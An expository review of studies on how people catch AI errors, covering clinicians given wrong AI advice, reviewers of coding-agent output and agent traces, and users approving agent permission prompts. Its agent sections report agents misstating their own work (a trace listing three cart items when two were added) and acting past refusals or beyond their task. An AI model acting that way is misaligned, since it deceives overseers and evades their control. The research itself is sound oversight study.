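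Here V_CR is the value of leaving a correct output alone, C_FA the cost of a false alarm, V_H the value of catching an error and C_M the cost of missing one. Flagging is worthwhile only when the reviewer's evidence is at least β* times as likely if the output is wrong as it is if the output is correct. If V_CR + C_FA equals V_H + C_M, β* is 49 when 2% of outputs are wrong and 1 when half are.

Real studies are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper cautions against reading this as better discernment, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI was not measurably different for correct and incorrect advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), relative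 AI reliance rose from 34% to 77% with supporting citations, while relative self-reliance fell from 92% to 35%. Citations would have looked like an obvious success if only the first change had been reported, and an obvious failure if only the second had.

The theory's formulas assume that impressions of wrong and correct outputs vary equally, which is often untrue, and Wixted recommends measures with weaker assumptions for applied work. The formulas also fail when a reviewer catches every error or raises no false alarm, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to adjust the counts slightly. Peh and colleagues add half to the errors caught and one to the total, so 3 out of 3 becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. With so few errors, the result depends largely on the adjustment.

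### Why a test may not predict the workplace

Half of the recommendations in Akhtar and colleagues' treatment group contain planted mistakes, whereas a deployed system might be wrong once in 50 or 100 cases. People who often see errors become wary, as the formula for β* implies they should, so the test is likely to understate the miss rate in real use. It can also make an intervention look better than it is. If 30% of outputs were wrong, the warning in the earlier example would cause barely more than one false alarm per extra error caught, instead of about 25.

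Low stakes distort results in the opposite direction. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those that found it recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. The sample is small, and the survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, but the pattern is plausible. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay participants, so much of the literature may overstate the problem among professionals. I don't expect the two distortions to cancel out neatly.

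Seven of the 22 experiments simulated the AI. Scripted errors give researchers control, but they may lack the patterns that an experienced user of a real system learns to recognise. Schemmer and colleagues note that people can tell good advice from bad only if the errors have some pattern. If the errors are entirely random, the best policy is to follow either the person's judgement or the AI's, whichever is more accurate on average.

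Most experiments are also short, and an afternoon with six cases is too little to measure complacency or loss of skill. Participants know they are in a study, and the doctors in Akhtar and colleagues' plan are first trained to evaluate a language model's output. A hospital whose staff lack this training should expect worse results. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish detecting errors from taking over when a system fails. For a driver who must take over, response time matters at least as much as H and F.

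A newer problem is that participants can use capable AI to do the checking. When Peh and colleagues gave their model a draft with errors together with the source, it corrected all of them in every run. A reviewer who pasted the draft into such a model could score perfectly without reading it. That score would be a fair estimate only for a workplace that allows the same shortcut. Researchers cannot easily replace the participants with AI either. When Peh and colleagues told a model to play careless candidates, it still mostly acted carefully.

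All these measures require someone to know which outputs are wrong, which is easy for a football fixture but hard for a ranking of job applicants. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, so the same ranking may be an error under one definition and correct under another. An assessor can still run the test, but must state whose definition it uses. Generated text can also be hard to classify as right or wrong, since a summary may be accurate in nine sentences and misleading in the tenth.

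Results also go out of date. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often organisations should repeat such tests after a software update or a change of staff. Peh and colleagues treat any change of model as a new test. In one of their tasks, the rate of a particular AI fault fell from 9 in 10 runs to 4 in 10 when they added six facts that made no difference to the human's job.

### How many planted errors are enough

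The number of wrong outputs in a test limits how precisely it can estimate the miss rate. For a margin of error E at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) / E²

where m is the miss rate and n the number of planted errors. If m is near 50%, a margin of 10 points either way takes about 96 errors, and a margin of 5 points takes about 384. Estimating automation bias as a difference between two groups takes more, about 192 judgements in each group for a margin of 10 points.

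A perfect score is less reassuring than it looks. If a reviewer catches all n planted errors, the miss rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. Peh and colleagues use the exact version of this rule to limit how often an AI alone could pass their test, and the arithmetic is the same for reviewers:

| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
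| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These figures assume that judgements are independent, which is rarely true. Some reviewers are more careful than others, so 20 judgements from one person provide less information than one judgement each from 20 people. If judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.2 (an assumed value), 5 reviewers who each face 20 errors provide about as much information as 21 independent judgements. Akhtar and colleagues' 25 doctors, who each face three errors, would provide about as much as 54. But all 25 see the same three errors, so if one happens to be glaring, adding doctors will not correct the estimate. Correcting it would require a wider variety of errors.

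At a realistic error rate of 2%, a test needs 4,800 outputs to include 96 wrong ones, which takes 80 hours at a minute per output. Researchers inflate the error rate largely for this reason. An organisation could instead measure discernment in a short test with many errors, then plant occasional errors in normal work over several months to see where reviewers set their threshold when they aren't expecting a test. It would need a reliable way to withdraw each planted error before anyone acted on it.

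## What experiments find when people receive AI advice

Studies of wrong AI advice report losses ranging from about 60 percentage points of accuracy to 0.2% of cases. Most of these studies come from medicine, where someone can usually establish the right answer afterwards. Some of this variation reflects real differences between tasks and people, but a large part depends on what the researchers compared and which denominator they used.

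### Advice that researchers made wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and others that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they thought came from a new AI product, but the researchers had scripted the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

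Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled incorrectly. However, the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The figures also compare good advice with bad advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done alone.

An eye-tracking study in the same review does include that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Missing a cancer because the AI didn't mark it is an omission error, and the whole difference counts as harm because the readers did better on the same cancers without help. The size of the effect is uncertain because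 the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

AI errors can also mislead doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, apparently the one whose plan Akhtar and colleagues registered. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult the AI's recommendations. The group whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given unaltered advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

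The control group also had AI advice, so the 14-point gap includes the loss of helpful advice as well as the harm from wrong advice. But the gap probably understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. The score appears to average all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the gap on those three cases was about 40 points among participants who did consult it. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, since every participant had taken it. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a countermeasure on 72 physicians with similar training.

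### Twelve harms in 5,264 readings

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model's predictions, four weeks apart, and half of them started with the model. Their accuracy was 83.2% alone and 91.7% with the model. In 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%, the pathologist was right alone but adopted a wrong prediction from the model, which the researchers counted as strict harm.

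However, the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists had few opportunities to be misled. The 12 harms are 10% of the wrong predictions and 35% of the 34 observations in which a pathologist who had been right without the AI saw a wrong prediction. A hospital whose AI makes more mistakes than this one should not expect harm in only 0.2% of its cases.

In the 120 observations where the model was wrong, the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its prediction 93 times (77.5%). That rate overstates automation bias, because in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong when working alone. The model tended to fail on cases that people found hard. The pathologists' accuracy on the 120 observations fell modestly, from 28% without the model to 22% with it.

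Even this estimate rests on little evidence. Each of the eight pathologists saw the same predictions, so the 120 observations come from 15 cases, 7 of them about where a metastatic tumour had originated. A few unusual slides could have changed the result considerably. Some of the 12 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency between a pathologist's two readings. The pathologists went from right to wrong another 20 times when the model's prediction was correct, although that was out of more than 4,300 observations.

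The same trial contains strong evidence of under-reliance. Of the 438 final diagnoses that were still wrong with the model's help, 344 were wrong even though the model had displayed the right answer. If the pathologists had accepted every prediction, they would have been right 97.7% of the time, 6 percentage points more often than they were. Accepting every prediction is still not a safe policy, because the model may do worse elsewhere. It was noticeably worse at telling primary from metastatic tumours when Guo and colleagues tested it on a related task with surgical specimens from two other hospitals.

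### Putting the studies on the same footing

In the dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The model was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases, and in the other 6 the physician abandoned a right answer that matched the model's.

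The published counts from the two studies give the following results:

| | Lung pathology | Dermatology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) | 92 of 736 (12.5%) |
| AI right: people right alone | 84.5% | 73.4% |
| AI right: people right with AI | 93.3% | 89.6% |
| AI wrong: people right alone | 28.3% | 52.2% |
| AI wrong: people right with AI | 21.7% | 33.7% |
| Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
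| Overall change in accuracy | +8.5 points | +11.8 points |

When wrong advice contradicted a correct answer, people in both studies abandoned that answer about a third of the time. The match is partly luck, given such small numbers, but the eye-tracking study found a fairly similar effect. Readers' detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, so they missed a little under half of what they would have detected alone.

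The table also makes the mammography result look less exceptional. Dratsch and others compared accuracy under right and wrong suggestions. The same comparison in the lung trial gives 93.3% and 21.7%, a gap of almost 72 points, larger than the gap for the inexperienced radiologists. But 56 points of that gap were present when the pathologists worked without the model, because the cases it got wrong were harder. Correct predictions raised accuracy by another 9 points, and wrong ones lowered it by only about 7. Attributing all 72 points to automation bias would overstate its effect about tenfold.

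This difficulty effect probably accounts for less of the mammography gap. Researchers who script errors can put them on cases that people would normally get right, whereas a real model's errors often fall on cases that are hard for everyone. Scripted errors can therefore turn more correct answers into wrong ones. They are a poor guide to the total harm from an existing model, but a useful warning about what might happen if a software fault caused errors on easy cases.

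In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and in 38.8% where it was hidden. Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion weren't copying it, so roughly two thirds of the apparent copying would have happened without any advice. The 17-point difference could be chance (P = 0.09), but the study was also too small to rule out a large effect.

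The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. The doctors in the comparison group had no reference works or other aids, which makes the assistant look better. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### How average benefit and harm fit together

An AI system can make people more accurate overall while making them less accurate whenever it is wrong. The overall change in accuracy is

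change = (1 − e) × b − e × h

where e is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, b is the gain in accuracy when the AI is right, and h is the loss when it is wrong. In the dermatology study, b is 16.1 points and h is 18.5. The model was right seven times as often as it was wrong, so the physicians gained 14.1 points from its right answers and lost 2.3 to its wrong ones, for a net gain of 11.8.

The benefit disappears when e reaches b / (b + h), which is about 47% in the dermatology study and 57% in the lung trial. These thresholds are too high for a model that starts to fail in new ways. Suppose the lung model began to err on ordinary cases, which pathologists get right about 85% of the time. If the pathologists still gave up 35% of their right answers, h would rise from 7 points to about 30, and the threshold would fall to 23%. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although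 telling a healthy patient that they have cancer causes a different kind of harm from telling a cancer patient that they are healthy.

Better average accuracy is still valuable, and the best evidence for it comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), which suggests that the AI did not lead readers to overlook more cancers overall. These results include the effects of any automation bias, but they don't show how often readers missed a cancer because the AI had missed it, so another clinic could not use them to predict results with a weaker system. The trial also did not measure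 deaths from breast cancer.

Colonoscopy studies suggest that AI can help doctors while they use it but may weaken their skills when they work without it. In a trial with 685 patients, AI that marks suspicious tissue during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and others studied procedures performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres adopted such a system. The detection rate in these procedures fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is probably the study behind the 6% loss of skill that Bengio and colleagues mention, but the fall is 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. Differences in patients or season might explain some of the fall, because the study compared two three-month periods and did not assign anyone at random.

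### Doctors' notes in real consultations

Experiments with written cases may exaggerate how readily doctors copy an AI, since a doctor seeing a patient can ask more questions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot in two Chinese hospitals with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. The chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments and gave the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, and consultations with patients who had used the chatbot on their own took 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41.

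The researchers looked for automation bias by testing whether a classifier could tell the notes of specialists who had received a report from the notes of those who had not. It did little better than guessing. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content, and it does make wholesale copying unlikely.

This result is much weaker evidence that the specialists caught the chatbot's mistakes. Their diagnoses agreed with the chatbot's in about two thirds of cases, and most of the rest had no diagnosis in the notes to compare. If the chatbot had been wrong in 3% of cases and the specialists had accepted every error, the other 97% of the notes could still have looked normal, and the classifier would probably have found nothing. A test of automation bias would have to identify the reports that were wrong and check what the specialists did with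 them.

### Good advice that people do not use

Access to a strong model sometimes makes little difference because doctors fail to benefit from its correct answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 as well as their usual references. According to Sánchez, the physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little from it. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

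A similar gap appeared with a much newer model. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US physicians to write treatment plans for real cases that general physicians had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate steps that the model had recommended, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the model exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case.

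Wu and colleagues calculate that the physicians would have done better than they did, and better than the model, if they had included its valuable recommendations. This is true but somewhat generous, because specialists had already determined which recommendations were valuable. A physician who accepted more advice would also have accepted some of the bad recommendations. The result does show that physicians can lose accuracy by leaving out good advice as well as through automation bias. In this study, omissions were also the larger problem for the AI systems, accounting for more than 80% of their potentially severe errors.

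### Outside medicine

Government offices also use algorithms to advise staff, but the evidence that people defer especially to machines is weaker in that setting. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Those in the third were civil servants. The researchers tested whether people would follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert, despite warning signs from other sources. They found no such tendency in any of the experiments.

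In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that they had become more alert after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits. If so, the result may not hold for civil servants elsewhere, or for Dutch ones in ten years.

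These experiments do not establish that officials catch an algorithm's errors. People who follow bad advice from machines and experts equally often would show no automation bias on this test, but they could still miss a very high share of errors. In an experiment cited by Sánchez, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was presented as coming from an AI or a human expert.

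### What explains the remaining differences

Any figure calculated over all cases depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists changed a right judgement to a wrong one after wrong AI advice in 7% of all assessments, 35 times the 0.2% in the lung trial. But the AI made substantial errors on about half of the images. If it was wrong in half of the assessments, the 7% would be about 14% of wrong outputs, which is close to the lung trial's 10%. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a type of DNA test, so a pathologist who moved from 26% to 24% could count as a case of automation bias. The paper also cites older medical studies in which users changed a right judgement to a wrong one in between 6% and 11% of consultations with a decision aid.

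Expertise matters in most of the studies, and it reduces the benefit of AI advice as well as the harm. Junior pathologists in the lung trial gained 12.5 points from the model and senior ones 4.4, because the juniors had more mistakes to correct. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report an extreme version of this difference. Twenty-one clinicians judged from written records whether children had autism, with AI help on half the cases. When the AI was wrong, clinicians still in training were never right, while fully trained ones were right 66.7% of the time. When the AI was right, the trainees did better than the trained clinicians (68.75% against 56.25%). This pattern would fit trainees following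 the AI more. But the AI's wrong advice covered only two children, and the percentages for it come from about ten decisions, so the exact figures mean very little. Clinicians were also highly confident whether or not the AI was right, which suggests that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to which cases need a second look.

The difficulty of a case limits how much harm wrong advice can do. On the easiest third of cases in the lung trial, the pathologists were right about 99% of the time with or without the model, and the model made no errors. On the hardest third, their accuracy rose from 60.4% without the model to 80.1% with it. All of the model's errors were among the cases in which it was least confident, but the pathologists did not see its confidence scores. AI errors are probably most dangerous on cases that a person could get right with some effort but would find tedious to check.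 The mammography and eye-tracking experiments contained many errors of this kind because their designers chose cases to include them.

The effect of showing advice before or after people make their own judgment is harder to assess. The dermatologists abandoned right answers as often as the pathologists, even though the dermatologists had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's and the pathologists had the prediction from the start of each assisted reading. But the two studies differed in too many other ways to conclude that order makes no difference. Agudo and others found that order mattered when people judged a defendant's guilt, and Cabitza and others found that each order caused different errors among doctors.

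## What experiments find when people supervise AI agents

A radiologist who uses an AI tool judges one suggestion about one image. An AI agent instead pursues a goal, such as adding a feature to a program or finding the cheapest museum pass, by taking many steps on its own, such as opening files, running commands and visiting websites. The person supervising it has two main chances to catch a mistake, when the agent pauses to ask permission for an action and when the person reviews the finished work.

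A person who approves an agent's actions sees a single step, often without knowing what the agent will do next, and has to judge whether the step is safe and whether it belongs to the task. Reviewing finished work means looking for a mistake that could have happened at any step, in work the reviewer didn't do. In both cases, people usually don't have their own answer to compare with the agent's, so researchers can't count how many correct judgements people abandoned because of the AI, but they can still measure the share of the agent's mistakes that people miss.

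### Reviewing finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing it over. Two tasks had correct code, two had code with an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had code with a silent defect that passed them. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

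Participants resolved silent defects in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results, a miss rate of 61%. Results varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped. Because the six defects produced such different results, the 61% average does not reliably predict how often people would miss another defect.

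The researchers also traced how far each review got:

| How the review ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

A generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without naming anything specific, was unlikely to expose the billing defect. A test with a cancelled charge would have been more sensible, but the faulty program handled cancellations correctly. A charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, exposed the defect.

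Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 29 of the 43 failures they stopped before testing any specific requirement of the task. A log showing that a reviewer ran tests is therefore weak evidence that they reviewed the code properly. In the five cases where participants misread the evidence, they may have looked at it without taking it in, as Parasuraman and Manzey would expect, or they may not have known what the right output was.

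### Confidence, skill and the effect of a visible failure

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all its requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which they failed to resolve a silent defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded (4.30 against 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the last three). The clinicians in Leroy and colleagues' autism study showed a similar pattern.

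People judged their own effort somewhat better. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. These ratings were useful only for comparing a person with themselves, because some people rate all their work as thorough. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time was presumably spent repairing it. Eye tracking and heart-rate data did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

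People with more Python skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's argument that people learn to spot faults by doing the work themselves, and they suggest that years of delegating to agents do not qualify someone to review their work.

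Detection rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their results. They chose more relevant checks and interpreted them better, but didn't check more often. One participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap. The suspicion was justified, since two thirds of the study's tasks contained a defect. Reviewers in ordinary work seldom learn what they missed, so feedback rarely improves their checking or puts them on guard.

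A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence that a single success makes reviewers less careful. Participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already met an obvious one in the same round. If their alertness had merely worn off, detection should have returned to roughly that rate, so chance probably accounts for part of the drop to 9%.

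### Reviewing the agent's record of its steps

Many agents display a trace, a record of their plans, actions and screenshots, so that people can see how the agent reached its result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well this works with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

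In one task in the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six of those, it could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right figure. In another task, the participant believed the agent's trace, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart held two.

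Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three kinds of summary. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study tested each format on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty could partly explain these results. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page.

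For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows below:

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
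| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. The miss rate was 46% with either interface. People found errors faster, but they also felt surer about the ones they missed.

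The estimates of these differences are all imprecise. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express them as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. For the time taken to find errors, g was −0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. For accuracy, g was 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94). For the rise in misplaced confidence, g was 0.85, and the interval (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes zero.

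The way the lists were made may explain that rise. The researchers wrote them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks added to people's confidence. A reviewer who relies on such a list is checking the agent's work against the agent's claims about it. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which several said they would not bother to do in everyday use, so ordinary reviewers may do worse than the 46% suggests.

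### Granting permission

Permission requests come earlier, when the person can still prevent the harm, but there are many of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle these requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent.

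About 77% of respondents say they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62% say they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These answers are self-reported, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care more about the subject than most, so actual habits are probably less careful.

Even a careful refusal may limit an agent less than the person thinks. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. The agent had permission to make those changes even though they were outside its task, so an approval prompt alone would not have been enough of a safeguard.

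Usage data show that people rarely refuse an AI agent's requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues quote an earlier figure of 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so many actions never reach a person. According to The Decoder, new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions, and users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

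The 97% agreement rate proves little by itself, because most prompts are probably harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they can object when they have something substantial to consider. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is much stronger evidence. While each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

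More than a thousand testers each saw one planted dangerous command, so sampling error is only about 2 percentage points either way. A larger doubt is whether testers behave like developers. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they had little to lose by approving a bad command because the code was not theirs. On the other hand, the planted command was obviously dangerous, and real ones can be subtler. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. The company also had a reason to welcome the result, since it was replacing human approval with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

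The published counts also suggest that a human would add little to the classifier. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused 6 of those, or 5%. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, so they were worse than usual at catching the commands it missed. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This isn't necessarily inconsistent with the test results, since someone examining one risky change is in a better position than a tester on the fiftieth prompt.

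### Beyond software work

Code is unusually easy to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, one well-chosen example could expose each silent defect. Participants also worked on small, artificial tasks with little at stake. A lawyer reviewing a contract drafted by an agent has more at stake but no automatic checks, so an assessor should not apply these studies' miss rates to such work. The ways reviewers failed are a better guide, because relying on generic checks and trusting a process that looks reasonable are not specific to programming. The aquarium errors involved ordinary web searches, though the people reviewing them worked in technology.

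Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, a miss rate of about 40% and a false override rate of about 6%.

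That looks far better than the testers' 13.6%, but the conditions were easier. The prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the whole day involved only 18 prompts. Some of the misses are also debatable. Thirty of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would appreciate, while only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

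Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed most of the decisions. They then blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. When a prompt appeared for one of these actions, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already done the screening. But Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

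All these experiments lasted minutes or hours, while supervising an agent can be part of someone's job for years. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They disliked the repetition and could not see whether their comments changed anything. A redesign added a filter that let them choose which conversations to read. This made the work more interesting, but they still doubted whether their comments had any effect. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors missed, so it does not show whether boredom made them worse at finding errors.

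## Whether training, explanations and warnings help operators

Operator understanding means knowing what an AI system can do, where it fails and what a given output means. The last of these is easy to overlook. If bleed-detection software leaves a scan unmarked, it may have found nothing or it may have failed to process the image. A radiologist who cannot tell the difference will treat the unmarked scan as stronger evidence against a bleed than it is.

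Operators need more than understanding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a framework by Sterz and others, in which effective overseers also have the power to intervene, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. A course on AI will not help a reviewer who is exhausted or cannot override the system.

To catch errors, operators need information that helps them tell which of the system's outputs are likely to be wrong, or an easy way to check them. An operator who knows only the system's overall accuracy cannot tell which outputs are wrong, so if the system is more accurate than the operator, the best policy is to accept every output.

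### Training and practice with failures

There is little evidence that AI literacy courses make people better at checking AI output. The courses teach how AI systems work and how to evaluate what they produce, and someone who knows that a language model can invent facts should check more often and have a better idea of where to look. But in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still did worse when the advice contained planted errors, so literacy training is not enough.

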